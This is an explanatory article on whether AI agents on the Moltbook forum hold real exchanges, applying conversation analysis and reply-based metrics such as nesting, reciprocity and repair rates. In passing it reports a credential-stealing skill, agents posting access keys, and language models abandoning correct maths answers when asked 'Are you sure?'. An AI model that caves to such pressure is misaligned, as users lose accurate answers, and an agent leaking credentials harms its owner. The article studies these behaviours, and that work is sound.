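# Conversation-analysis measures as a test of whether AI agent communities hold real exchanges

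## What are agent communities, and what is being asked of them?

An agent community is an online forum whose members are AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a message, with little or no human direction at each step. The best-known agent community is Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026 and received millions of comments within weeks. Researchers who collected those comments wanted to know whether the agents were talking with one another or only posting in the same place. To find out, some borrowed ideas from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk turn by turn, and from education research on online discussion.

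A chatbot waits for a person to type something and then answers. An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model gives it a stretch of text, which may include instructions, a web page or the result of its last action. The model writes what to do next, and the software does it and adds the result to the text. The model can respond only to what is in that text, so an agent that never loads the replies to its post cannot answer them, however good it is at conversation.

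Most earlier groups of agents were part of experiments. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers put between 25 and 1,000 agents into simulated environments and fixed the rules of interaction beforehand. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the designers of such simulations give the agents goals, memory and a social setting in order to bring out social behaviour. Moltbook provides much less of this structure. Anyone who runs an agent can send it there, and the platform gives the agents no common task.

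### A forum for programs

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, built Moltbook with his own AI agent. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the agent to do more than answer his emails, and imagined a site where bots could spend their spare time "with their own kind". The site is laid out like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts, and vote them up or down. The votes count toward a reputation score called karma. People may watch, but the rules bar them from posting.

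People can get around the rule. A Wired reporter got in by copying the commands an agent would send. In February 2026 the platform added a puzzle that a language model solves faster than a person, but a person can have a model solve it. An owner can also tell an agent what to write. "Agent-written" therefore strictly means only that the text came through an agent's account.

Each thread on the site is a tree. An agent can comment directly on a post, which creates a top-level comment at depth 1, or reply to another comment, which creates a nested reply at depth 2 or more. Some papers start counting at 0 instead. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) map who addresses whom by treating every comment as an arrow from its writer to the writer of the post or comment it answers.

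Registration counts overstate how many agents post and comment. The front page showed more than 2.8 million registered agents in mid-February and about 2.9 million in June, but only some 207,000 of the June total had a verified human owner. Registering takes a single request to the server, and in early February the security firm Wiz found that 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia (2026), working with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents.

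Moltbook now belongs to Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. According to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), Meta announced the purchase in March 2026 without disclosing the price, and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. The site was still running late in the year. The early studies describe the site before the sale, since Chen and colleagues stopped collecting data on 16 February and Zerhoudi and colleagues on 9 March, the day before Meta's announcement.

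### One agent's visit

Moltbook's agents run mainly on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's own computer, connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, and passes text to a language model of the owner's choice. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three parts of OpenClaw. The gateway manages connections and runs tools. Skills are text files of instructions for particular jobs. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a list of recurring tasks.

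A person has to start an agent's registration on Moltbook. Willison (2026) described the procedure in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, published within days of the launch. The owner sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file. The agent reads the file, downloads the platform's other instruction files, registers an account and sends back a claim link. The owner then posts a message on X to confirm ownership. The skill file also contains an entry about visiting Moltbook for the agent to copy into its own list of routine tasks. The interval between visits was four hours or more at launch and 30 minutes from 5 February.

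From then on a visit goes roughly like this:

1. The timer fires. The agent finds the Moltbook entry on its list and sees from a stored timestamp that a visit is due.
2. It fetches the current checklist, a file called heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server. It takes a fresh copy each time, so the platform's operators can alter the routine of every agent by editing one file.
3. It does some housekeeping. In the early version that Glama's *Moltbook* summarises, the agent looks for an update to the skill file, confirms that its owner has claimed the account, and checks its private messages.
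4. It loads a feed of posts, and considers writing one of its own if a day or more has passed since the last.
5. It explores, and may vote, comment or follow another agent.
6. It notes the time of the visit, alerts its owner only if something needs a human decision, and stops.

That early checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts. This was perhaps an oversight, since the sample status report in Glama's summary has an agent replying to two comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files and found that the step first appeared around 1 March, in a redesign that made it the top priority. A log from the chatbot vendor ChatBotKit shows a visit of this later kind. The agent loads its dashboard, opens the comments on two of its posts, starts answering them, and looks for popular posts to upvote. The log is undated and apparently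 comes from software other than OpenClaw, so it doesn't show how common such visits are.

### Discussion or announcements

Forty comments under a post may be a discussion, in which the commenters question and correct one another, or forty separate announcements. The comment count doesn't distinguish between the two, and neither do many of the usual statistics about online communities. For example, Garcia and his co-authors found that activity on Moltbook is distributed much as it is on human forums, with a few posts and agents accounting for a large share of it. Researchers can learn something from this about how attention spreads, but not whether the commenters are responding to one another.

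In February 2026 Chen and colleagues named the second possibility "parallel monologue". They were studying Moltbook as a place of informal learning and had already noticed that the agents made statements far more often than they asked questions. They then found that 93 per cent of the comments were attached directly to the post rather than to another comment. The comments were long and substantial, but the researchers judged them to be "independent micro-essays rather than conversational turns".

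Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, treated the question as an engineering problem. They asked whether agents left to themselves engage with each other's content or "merely produce text in proximity". Their term "interaction theater" describes a forum that looks busy while its agents exchange little information. They too noted that nested replies were rare, but they rely mostly on the wording of the comments, most of which shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post above them.

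The two names rest on different kinds of evidence, though they sound interchangeable. A top-level comment can be a good answer to the post. Ten people who each answer a question on an advice forum can produce ten top-level comments and no nested replies without any failure of communication. Position in the tree shows, at most, that the commenters were not addressing one another. When Chen and colleagues call the comments "independent", they claim more than position alone can show. Shekkizhar and Earle's comparison of wording tests independence more directly.

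Jean Piaget observed a similar pattern among young children in the 1920s. In *The Language and Thought of the Child*, he used the term "collective monologue" for talk in which several children speak in each other's company, each about his or her own activity, without making sure that the others are listening or have understood. Piaget attributed this to the egocentrism of early childhood, which children outgrow, and there is no reason to apply that explanation to software.

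### Three claims

People who say that agents do, or do not, "interact" on Moltbook may have any of three claims in mind:

- Agents post in reply form. They use the comment and reply functions, so that their text hangs from someone else's.
- Their replies answer what was said. What a reply contains depends on what the earlier message contained.
- The exchange changes what someone does next. An agent acts differently afterwards because of what passed between it and another.

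Shekkizhar and Earle reproduce two comments that show how a comment can have the form of a reply without answering the post. Under a post promoting a payment network's speed, one agent objected that speed is the easy part, and that what matters is whether payments are final, whether fees are predictable and what happens in a partial outage. That objection makes sense only under a post about payments. Under a post introducing a digital-identity service, another agent wrote "Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote!", which would fit under any post.

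Even a good reply may not change anything. The agent that advertised the payment network, for example, may never have loaded the objection. An agent can also change without replying. Chen and colleagues reproduce a post warning that a scan of 286 downloadable skills had found one that stole credentials while disguised as a weather tool. An agent that read this and deleted its weather skill would have learned from another agent without leaving a comment for a researcher to count.

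These claims require different evidence. The site's database records which posts have the form of a reply. Judging whether a reply answers the earlier post requires comparing the two texts, using a word count, a language model or a human reader. Evidence that an agent changed would have to come from its later behavior, some of which happens on its owner's computer, where people studying the forum can't see it. Chen and colleagues say they cannot measure whether the agents learn from the community.

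It is unclear how much a typical agent could learn. Chen and colleagues describe OpenClaw as a system with persistent memory, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. The launch instructions that Willison copied out include storing the time of the agent's last visit in memory, so at least some information persists between visits. Whether the agent also retains the content of threads probably depends on how its owner configured it, and Shekkizhar and Earle had no access to the agents' configurations.

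### What depends on the answer

Software companies are building systems in which several agents divide up a job, and protocols that let agents from different makers exchange messages. Shekkizhar and Earle point out that these efforts rest on the assumption that agents, once connected, will negotiate, coordinate and solve problems together. All of that requires agents to take account of what others have written. A developer who monitors such a system by counting messages could easily mistake unrelated output for teamwork.

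Correcting harmful posts also depends on real exchange. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that moderation, reputation and scrutiny by other users help contain harmful content on human platforms, but only if people really take part. They found access keys and descriptions of cyberattacks in public posts on Moltbook. If an agent publishes its owner's access key, another agent's reply helps only if it warns about the key and the first agent reads it.

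Chen and colleagues are more concerned with forums where people learn. They draw on a theory of knowledge building in which ideas improve because participants challenge and refine each other's contributions. They fear that agents, which already write on Stack Overflow and Reddit, could dilute the discussions that human learners rely on if they comment in parallel there too.

How much we can learn about any of this from Moltbook is open to dispute. Its agents have no shared objective, and Shekkizhar and Earle acknowledge that agents with defined tasks and structured protocols may behave very differently. They present their findings as a picture of what agents do by default, but even that may be too strong, since each OpenClaw agent that followed the routine was working through a checklist the platform had written for it.

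## What counts as an exchange in conversation analysis?

Chen and colleagues faulted Moltbook's comments for not being "conversational turns". That judgement depends on what counts as a turn, which conversation analysis describes in detail. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed the field in California in the 1960s and 1970s. They transcribed recordings of ordinary talk closely enough to show silences in tenths of a second.

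Conversation analysis assumes that if recorded conversations are orderly, it is because the speakers made them orderly for each other, as Schegloff and Sacks explain in *Opening up Closings* (1973). An analyst should therefore judge whether a remark is a question, or a silence is rude, by how the other people in the conversation treated it.

### Who speaks next

In nearly all conversation one person speaks at a time. Nobody fixes the order of speakers or the length of their turns beforehand, yet the next speaker usually starts with little or no gap. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), explained this with one kind of unit and a few rules. A speaker builds a turn out of words, phrases, clauses or sentences. Listeners can tell roughly where such a unit will end, and at that point the turn may pass to someone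 else. These options then apply, in order:

1. If the speaker has picked out the next speaker, for instance by asking someone a question, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the same options apply at the end of the next unit.

A listener is obliged to speak only if the speaker picks them out; otherwise listeners "may, but need not" speak. A forum post addressed to nobody in particular is like a remark to a whole room, so by these rules no particular member is obliged to reply.

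The rules also give people a reason to listen. Anyone who might want to speak has to follow the current turn, if only to find out when it ends and whether the speaker has picked someone else. Sacks and colleagues note that this reason does not depend on interest or politeness. A forum has no such mechanism, since an agent can post at any moment, whether or not it has loaded anything the others wrote.

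Sacks and colleagues also compared conversation with debates and ceremonies, where the order of speakers is set in advance. Turns there are longer because speakers string several sentences together. Forum comments have no fixed order, but nobody can take over after a writer's first sentence either. Long comments are therefore expected on a forum, so the length of Moltbook's "micro-essays" is weak evidence that their writers were ignoring each other.

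### Pairs of actions

A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Schegloff and Sacks called these adjacency pairs. Each consists of two utterances by different speakers, one directly after the other. The parts have a fixed order and must match in type, so a greeting cannot be the second part of a pair that begins with a question. Once someone has recognisably produced a first part, that speaker should stop at the next possible point and another should produce the matching second part.

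Ending a telephone call takes a goodbye from each speaker, even though one would be enough to announce the end. Schegloff and Sacks explain that the second goodbye shows the first speaker that the other person understood what the first was for and is willing to go along with it. A caller who says goodbye and leaves no room for an answer comes across as angry or brusque.

In conversation analysis, an utterance is an answer because of its position in the conversation, not its wording or grammar. "It's raining" is normally a remark about the weather, but it is an answer when it follows "Are you walking to work?" Software that classifies comments one at a time can therefore find sentences that look like questions, but it can't tell which comments are answers.

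The reply about rain shares no words with the question, yet anyone would see that the two are connected. In a later chapter, *The Organization of Sequences as a Source of Coherence in Talk-in-Interaction*, Schegloff argued that the structure of a sequence can itself make talk coherent. This is a reason to be cautious about any measure that uses shared vocabulary to detect connection.

### When an answer is missing

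Very few of the things left unsaid at any moment in a conversation are missing, in the sense that someone was expected to say them. Schegloff (1968), in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, worked out this distinction from recordings of telephone calls involving the police. The person who picked up the telephone spoke first in every call but one. In that call, the police rang the American Red Cross, someone lifted the receiver, and after a second of silence the caller said "Hello".

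Schegloff looked for a rule that would explain this call as well as the others. He proposed that a telephone's ring is a summons, like calling out someone's name, and that a summons makes an answer due. The person called usually speaks first because they are answering the summons. In this call that answer didn't come, so the caller summoned again.

Schegloff named the underlying property conditional relevance. Once the first action occurs, people can expect the second. If the second occurs, they hear it as a response to the first, and if it doesn't, it is "officially absent". His evidence is what people do when no answer comes. They repeat the summons, though his impression is that they do so no more than three to five times, and they draw conclusions. A caller who lets the telephone ring for a while decides that nobody is home. If the other person is plainly awake and in the room, the summoner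 can't explain the silence that way and takes it as a snub. The silent person can dispute the particular conclusion ("I didn't hear you"), but can't deny that the silence called for some conclusion.

Pairs differ in how long the second part may take. An answer to a summons has to come at once, but an answer to a question can come after a considerable silence or after other talk. Another question and answer can be inserted before the original answer, which postpones it without cancelling it. In Schegloff's example, someone who hears "Have you seen Jim yet?" first asks whether Jim is in town, learns that he arrived yesterday, and only then says no.

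### What a reply reveals

Analysts can't observe a listener's understanding directly, but Sacks and colleagues argue that the next turn often displays it. If Ann says something and Ben apologises, Ben has taken the remark as a complaint. Ann can see this too, and in the third turn she can confirm Ben's understanding by letting the apology stand or correct it by saying that she was only asking.

The 1974 paper calls this a proof procedure for the analysis of turns, and conversation analysts now call it the next-turn proof procedure. The paper adds that students of literature and other texts lack this resource, since a novel doesn't normally come with its readers' responses. A forum thread is in between, because it is written text but often contains the responses.

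The procedure suits the study of agents because an analyst only has to establish what a reply treats the earlier message as doing, not whether a language model understands anything. On Moltbook, the agent that objected to a payment network's boast about speed treated the post as a sales claim and disputed its relevance. A generic "Great insight!" comment shows no particular understanding of the post above it.

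A next turn is still an imperfect record of how someone heard the last one. Goodwin and Goodwin (1987), in *Concurrent Operations on Talk*, point out that a reply may treat a turn differently from how the person replying heard it. People respond to the part that suits their purposes, or knowingly take a complaint as a joke. Someone who understood but said nothing leaves the analyst no evidence.

### Repair

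Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks use "repair" for all the ways people handle problems of speaking, hearing and understanding (*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, 1977). The term is broader than "correction" because repair doesn't require a mistake. A speaker who searches for a name is engaged in repair, and so is a listener who asks the speaker to repeat something after a noisy lorry passes.

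The person who points out the trouble is not always the one who fixes it. The 1977 paper distinguishes pointing out trouble from fixing it. Either the original speaker or someone else can do each, which gives four combinations, and the paper's recordings contain examples of all four.

| Who points to the trouble | Who fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Someone says "this year" and at once changes it to "this quarter". |
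| Another person | The speaker | Dan says that Al is here. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well he was." |
| The speaker | Another person | Someone can't think of a writer's first name, and the listener supplies it. |
| Another person | Another person | Someone describes a group as "playing around", and the listener changes this to "fooling around". |

Listeners can point to trouble in several ways, some more exact than others. "Huh?" doesn't specify what went wrong. "Who?" indicates that the problem is a person's name, and "Met whom?" repeats part of the sentence to show where the name belongs. "You mean" followed by a guess offers an interpretation for the speaker to accept or reject.

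People correct themselves far more often than others correct them, and most self-corrections happen within the same turn. When a listener points out a problem, the repair usually takes several turns. The original speaker can also correct a misunderstanding later, after a reply reveals it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, call this third-position repair.

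People initiate repair often in conversation, about once every 1.4 minutes in a cross-language study cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). The paper also cites evidence that people initiate repair less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. A shortage of repair may therefore reflect participants' expectations of each other as well as their abilities.

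Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, respond when a user questions their answers to mathematics problems. One follow-up was "Are you sure?" Another suggested the number 36, which was wrong for every problem. After "Are you sure?", a DeepSeek model kept only 57 per cent of the correct answers it had given to solvable problems, so it often "repaired" answers that had nothing wrong with them. GPT-4o kept 99 per cent of its correct answers, but also most of its wrong ones. An exchange can therefore have the outward form of a repair sequence even when there was no trouble to repair, or when the trouble was left unresolved.

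In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agent forums. They look for a challenge to a comment, the return of its author, and a clarification or correction. Their "challenge" is broader than the 1977 definition because it includes disagreement and demands for evidence. Someone who writes "Source?" may understand the claim but doubt it.

### Agreeing and disagreeing

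A question calls for an answer, but many pairs allow more than one kind of second part, and speakers treat these differently. In *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments*, Pomerantz (1984) studied how people respond to evaluations. If one guest calls the soup delicious, another who agrees will typically say so at once, without explanation. A guest who disagrees tends to pause, say "well", agree in part, and give a reason. Conversation analysts call agreement the preferred response here and disagreement the dispreferred one.

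"Preferred" describes how people build the turn. Schegloff and colleagues state that the term does not refer to anyone's motives. A guest who hates the soup and enjoys arguing, for example, may still begin a disagreement with "well". Which response is preferred also depends on what came before. After "I'm so stupid", disagreement is preferred. A compliment creates conflicting preferences, because accepting it means agreeing with the speaker but also comes close to praising oneself.

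Agreement is the ordinary response to most evaluations, so a high rate of agreement among agents does not by itself show that they are failing to converse. But Pomerantz also found that people offer a second evaluation when they have had access to the thing being evaluated. A guest who hasn't tried the soup, for example, is in no position to call it delicious. An agent that writes "Great insight!" is in effect claiming to have understood the insight, but the comment contains nothing to support that claim.

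It is uncertain how far these patterns extend to writing. *Agreements and Disagreements in a Computer-Mediated Discussion* (Baym, 1996) analysed an online group that discussed soap operas, and its findings about agreement and disagreement differed from earlier ones. Delay, at least, doesn't signal hesitation on a forum, since someone who disagrees ten minutes after a post appears may have only just seen it.

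### Uptake, grounding and interactivity

Studies of agent forums often ask whether comments show "uptake", a word that comes largely from outside conversation analysis. The philosopher J. L. Austin used it in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He distinguished what a speaker literally says, what the speaker does in saying it (warning, promising, criticising), and what effect it has on the hearer. In Austin's sense, uptake is the hearer's grasp of both the meaning and the act. If I shout that the ice is thin and you don't hear me, or think I am joking, I haven't succeeded in warning you. Abbaschian uses Austin's distinction to describe a misunderstanding in which the listener hears the words correctly but mistakes the act.

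Education researchers used "uptake" in a sense that is easier to observe. James Collins, who studied reading lessons in the early 1980s, used it for a teacher's question that builds on what a pupil has just said. Martin Nystrand and his colleagues later coded classroom questions for uptake on a larger scale. For example, a pupil might say that a character committed a crime because he was jealous. "What was he jealous of?" would count as uptake, but "Good. What happens in chapter four?" would not, because it accepts the answer and moves on.

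A message can receive uptake in one sense but not the other. If an agent reads a warning about a malicious skill and silently deletes the skill, the warning has received something close to uptake in Austin's sense but none in the classroom sense. Comments can provide direct evidence only of uptake in the classroom sense.

Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer joined the two ideas in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989). They argued that a speaker can't contribute to a conversation alone. One person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of understanding it, until both believe it has been understood well enough for their purpose. They called this process grounding. The evidence may be weak, such as continued attention, or stronger, such as a relevant next remark, an "uh-huh", a paraphrase, or a word-for-word repetition. Clark and Schaefer ranked repetition near the top, which makes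 sense for someone taking down a telephone number, but it is less convincing from a language model, which can copy a phrase from a post as easily as it can write anything else.

The communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli proposed a stricter standard in 1988. In two-way communication, messages merely flow in both directions. In reactive communication, a message responds to an earlier one. Communication is fully interactive only when a later message also takes account of how earlier messages related to one another, which requires at least three messages. For example, a customer who complains "You've sent me the same link twice" is responding to how the other side's replies related to the customer's requests. By this definition, a good top-level comment on a forum is normally reactive. To be fully interactive, it would also have to take account of the exchange around it.

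### One thread, written twice

Suppose an agent posts, "My backup script stopped after last night's update. Has anyone else seen this?" The agent is reporting a problem and asking a question, and most readers would also take the post as a request for help.

In the parallel version, three agents comment directly on the post. One says backups are the basis of trust between an agent and its owner. Another says it keeps three backup copies of everything. The third writes "Great point about reliability!", praising a claim the post never made. All three comments are loosely on topic, but none answers the question, and each would read the same without the other two.

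In the second version the same post leads to a chain of six comments, each attached to the one before:

1. Another agent asks, "The nightly script or the hourly one?" This initiates repair, because the post doesn't make clear which script it is about. It also opens a second question inside the first.
2. The author writes, "The nightly one." This completes the repair and answers the inserted question.
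3. The other agent writes, "Mine too. The update changed the clock, so now it runs at noon." This answers the original question and offers an explanation. It also displays an understanding of the post, namely that the script had stopped running at night.
4. The author replies, "No, I mean it never starts." This is third-position repair, which corrects the understanding that the previous comment displayed.
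5. The other agent writes, "Then check the file permissions. The update reset mine." This revises the explanation and gives advice.
6. The author writes, "That was it, thanks." This accepts the advice and reports that it worked.

The fourth comment is the clearest case of interactivity in Rafaeli's sense because it is about the third commenter's interpretation of the original post. In the sixth, the author goes further and says the exchange changed what they did, but readers have no other evidence of this.

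Shared vocabulary would be a poor sign of an exchange here. The author's three replies have almost no words in common with the post, whereas two of the parallel comments repeat its topic word, "backup". Nesting does distinguish the two versions, since the first has no nested replies and the second has five. But a single top-level comment that read "Yes, the update reset the permissions, change them back" would have answered the question just as well without any nesting.

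### From speech to forums

The founders of conversation analysis based their account on talk, and parts of it depend on sound and shared time. Online posts most obviously lack the precise timing between one turn and the next. Two agents can post at the same moment without drowning each other out, so neither has to give way, and an hour's gap between comments means little. Much repair is also hidden. The most common kind in speech is speakers correcting themselves in mid-turn, which leaves hardly any trace in writing because a writer can fix a sentence before posting it. Less visible repair in a forum than in spoken conversation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants understand each other less well.

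Adjacency applies better online, though in an altered form. In *Interactional Coherence in CMC* (1999), the linguist Susan Herring described how online systems display messages in the order they arrive, so unrelated messages often separate a remark from its response. People compensated by naming the person they were answering or quoting the earlier message. The reply link on sites like Reddit and Moltbook partly serves the same purpose by placing a response under its target, however late it comes. The theory can accommodate answers that do not come next in time. Sacks and colleagues note that a spoken answer has to come next because of the turn-taking system, rather than anything about questions as such.

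A reply link does not establish a comment's place in a conversation. When several people answer a spoken question, each later speaker has normally heard the earlier answers and can be expected to take them into account. Forty comments, however, can all link directly to one post without any of their writers having seen the others. The link is also only a setting that the writer's software fills in, so an agent may answer a comment but attach its reply to the post.

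Conditional relevance is the hardest part to transfer to a forum. Schegloff's callers could treat silence as meaningful because they had some idea of who was there to answer. On a forum, silence could almost always mean that nobody saw the message. The case for calling a reply missing is weakest when a post makes a statement to nobody in particular. It is stronger when the post asks a question, and stronger still when the question names one agent and that agent has since written elsewhere in the same thread. The best evidence would be a participant treating the reply as missing, for instance by asking again or remarking on the silence.

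Agents complicate the analysis because the theory treats the rules of talk as norms, which people can break and hold each other to. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) describes how most commercial voice assistants instead wait for a silence of a certain length and then respond, so they may answer an "uh-huh" that was only meant to show attention. Users adapt by controlling when and how they speak near the device. An agent on a forum may similarly return to a thread because a timer has fired, whether or not anyone is waiting for an answer. If it stays away, the silence may reflect its schedule, so it does not support Schegloff's inference from silence to a snub.

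## How are turn-taking, adjacency pairs and uptake turned into numbers?

A conversation analyst may spend days on a few seconds of talk, and nobody can read millions of Moltbook comments that closely. Researchers instead compute numbers from the author, time, reply link and text that the site records for each comment. The reply links and times are enough to score turn-taking. Scoring adjacency pairs and uptake also requires deciding what a piece of text does, which is much harder to automate.

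### Turn-taking

Suppose agent A writes a post, and six comments follow:

1. B comments on the post.
2. C comments on the post.
3. A replies to B's comment.
4. B replies to A's reply.
5. D comments on the post.
6. C comments on the post again.

The nesting rate is the number of nested replies divided by the total number of comments. Comments 3 and 4 are nested, so the rate here is 2/6. Zhang and colleagues use it as their basic measure of back-and-forth, because forum members can hardly argue over a claim if nobody answers anyone's comments. It is a proxy for the simplest feature of turn-taking, that one participant's turn follows and addresses another's. But the post is also a turn, and answers to it don't raise the rate.

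The rate also doesn't show how the replies are arranged. Three agents who all answer the same comment add three nested replies to a thread, and so do three agents who form a chain, each answering the one before. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) distinguishes these cases by depth, giving the post a depth of 0 and every comment a depth one greater than that of whatever it answers. The maximum depth in the example is 3, at comment 4. Depth stands for the length of a sequence in which each turn responds to the last. One long chain can set the maximum for a thread of hundreds of comments, so Eziz also averages the number of direct replies at each depth. In the example, the post has four direct replies, the top-level comments average a quarter of a reply each, and comment 3 has one.

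A deep chain may still bring in a new agent at every step, with nobody ever hearing back from the agent they addressed. Reciprocity is meant to detect hearing back:

reciprocity = pairs of accounts that have each replied to the other ÷ pairs in which at least one has replied to the other

Eziz treats a comment on a post as a reply to the post's author. The example therefore has three pairs, A–B, A–C and A–D. Only A and B have replied to each other, so reciprocity is 1/3.

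This figure depends heavily on the denominator. A researcher who leaves out comments on the post counts only the pair A–B and gets a reciprocity of 1. One who counts directions instead of pairs finds four (B to A, A to B, C to A, D to A), two of which are reciprocated, and gets 1/2. All three calculations are reasonable, but their results aren't comparable.

Re-entry is the share of comments whose writer has already commented in the thread. It is a proxy for returning to a conversation after others have spoken. The second comments by B and C qualify, so re-entry is 2/6. A's reply doesn't qualify, because Eziz's formula counts only earlier comments and A had written only the post. If the post counted, re-entry would be 3/6.

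C's second comment raises re-entry even though it doesn't answer anyone. C might have returned with a new thought about the post or pasted the same advertisement twice. Shekkizhar and Earle found one Moltbook agent that commented 1,002 times on a single post, which would give that thread a very high re-entry score. Re-entry is therefore easier to interpret alongside reciprocity or the length of the longest alternating exchange between two agents, which Eziz also reports.

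### Whether a reply comes, and how soon

These measures leave out time. Eziz treats the forum as an operations research problem, in which each comment is a job waiting for service, and separates two possible reasons for poor service. Most comments may never get a reply, or replies may come late.

The calculation starts with a time limit, such as five minutes. Three shares then describe what happens to comments:

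- q is the share of comments that get a direct reply within the limit.
- π is the share that get a direct reply at any time before the data end.
- φ is the share of those answered comments whose reply came within the limit.

So q = π × φ. Suppose that in the example A answered B after 20 seconds, B answered A after ten minutes, and the data cover another day after that. Two of the six comments got a reply, so π is 2/6. One of the two replies came within five minutes, so φ is 1/2 and q is 1/6. With a limit of one hour, φ rises to 1 and q to 1/3. π counts only replies to comments, so the four comments on A's post don't count as replies.

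The equation holds only if all three shares refer to the same comments, which Eziz calls the risk set. A comment written two minutes before the data end hasn't had five minutes to get a reply, so it shouldn't be recorded as ignored. Eziz therefore includes a comment only if the data cover the full time limit after it or if it got a reply within the limit. If C's last comment came two minutes before the end, it drops out, and q becomes 1/5. The rule produces a slight upward bias, because a very late comment counts if it gets a quick answer but not if it gets none.

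Separating π from φ shows where an improvement would help. For small changes,

change in q ≈ φ × (change in π) + π × (change in φ)

Eziz measured values close to π = 0.10 and φ = 0.98 in Moltbook's first week. At those values, raising π by five percentage points would add almost five points to q, while making every remaining slow reply arrive in time would add only 0.2 points. On such a forum, getting agents to reply at all would therefore raise q much more than getting them to reply faster.

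Eziz also estimates the chance that a thread reaches depth K as q to the power K − 1. If q is 0.1, one thread in ten would reach depth 2 and one in a hundred would reach depth 3. This treats a thread as a single line of comments. A thread with five top-level comments has five chances of reaching depth 2, so if those chances are independent, its chance of doing so is 41 per cent rather than 10. The formula better describes one comment and its descendants than a whole thread.

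For turn-taking, π describes whether anyone takes the next turn, and φ describes the gap before they do. Gaps are informative in speech. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) recorded 78 university students of German doing a spot-the-difference task, once with a classmate and once with a voice-based AI. The time from the partner's last word to the student's first averaged 0.32 seconds with a classmate and 0.61 with the AI. Students spoke for 48 per cent of the session with a classmate and 37 per cent with the AI. A forum has no close equivalent of either measure, because its members don't all take part at the same time, as speakers do.

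### Adjacency pairs

Since the first part of an adjacency pair makes the second due, the natural measure is a conditional probability. Zhang and colleagues estimate two:

- follow-up rate = Pr(reply | challenge)
- repair rate = Pr(repair | challenge)

The vertical bar means "given". The follow-up rate is the share of identified challenges that received a reply. Here, a challenge is a reply that disputes whether an earlier comment is correct, supported, clear or appropriate. A repair is an attempt to resolve the challenge by clarifying, correcting oneself, apologising and adjusting, or supplying evidence.

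Zhang and colleagues find challenges and repairs by searching for listed phrases. "Source?", "that's wrong" and "what do you mean" mark a challenge, and "to clarify", "I meant" and "fair point" mark a repair. They chose phrases that would rarely produce false positives, so the lists miss a great deal. The invented exchange about a broken backup script, for example, contained two repairs but none of the phrases they give as examples. They also search for challenges only in nested comments. Most Moltbook comments are made directly under a post, and this method leaves any objections among them out of the denominator.

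The rates differ in who has to respond. The follow-up rate counts a reply from anyone, even a bystander who writes "good question." Direct repair requires the challenged author to answer the challenge itself. Thread repair, a looser version, counts a repair-like comment within the next several comments or a set time, in case agents reply in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues also record whether the challenged author comments anywhere below the challenge, which they call original-author return. This is close to Schegloff's conditional relevance, since a challenge makes a response due from a particular person. But it also counts an author who returns only to thank a third agent.

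The measured repair rate depends heavily on the detector, as the Reddit results show. The phrase lists found a direct repair after 2.6 per cent of challenges there. When Zhang and colleagues had language models judge a sample of 500 Reddit challenges, GPT-5.4 found substantive repair after 47.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 22.2 per cent. Part of the gap between the phrase lists and the models arises because the phrase lists counted only repairs in the author's direct reply. But the two models also differed by about a factor of two on the same sample. A repair rate is useful for comparing forums scored by the same method, but it is a poor estimate of how much repair a forum contains.

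A conditional probability also needs a baseline. If half of all challenges get a reply, but so do half of all other comments, the challenge made no difference. In the Reddit data, Zhang and colleagues pair each challenge with a comment at the same depth in the same thread that challenges nobody. The difference between the two reply rates is better evidence than either rate alone that people treat a challenge as requiring an answer.

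Another approach keeps the idea of a first and a second part but doesn't require a reply link. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DELICHESS*, had groups of two to five people discuss chess puzzles in a shared chat, where messages simply follow one another. Trained annotators labelled each of the 7,667 messages with its main function, such as proposing an answer, giving reasons or asking for reasons. The researchers then looked at the three messages after each "trigger" and checked whether someone else had produced a suitable response. They used five pairings:

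| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Asking for reasons | Giving reasons |
| Exploring alternatives | Evaluating, criticising or giving reasons |
| Giving reasons | Agreeing |
| Giving reasons or criticising | Moving the group toward a decision |
| Drawing people into the discussion | A response about the task, or moving toward a decision |

The score is the share of triggers that get at least one such response. Zhu and colleagues call this measure uptake, although it is closer to a loose adjacency pair. Only the first row is an adjacency pair in the strict sense. A person who gives reasons may hope for agreement, but it isn't very unusual for the others to stay silent.

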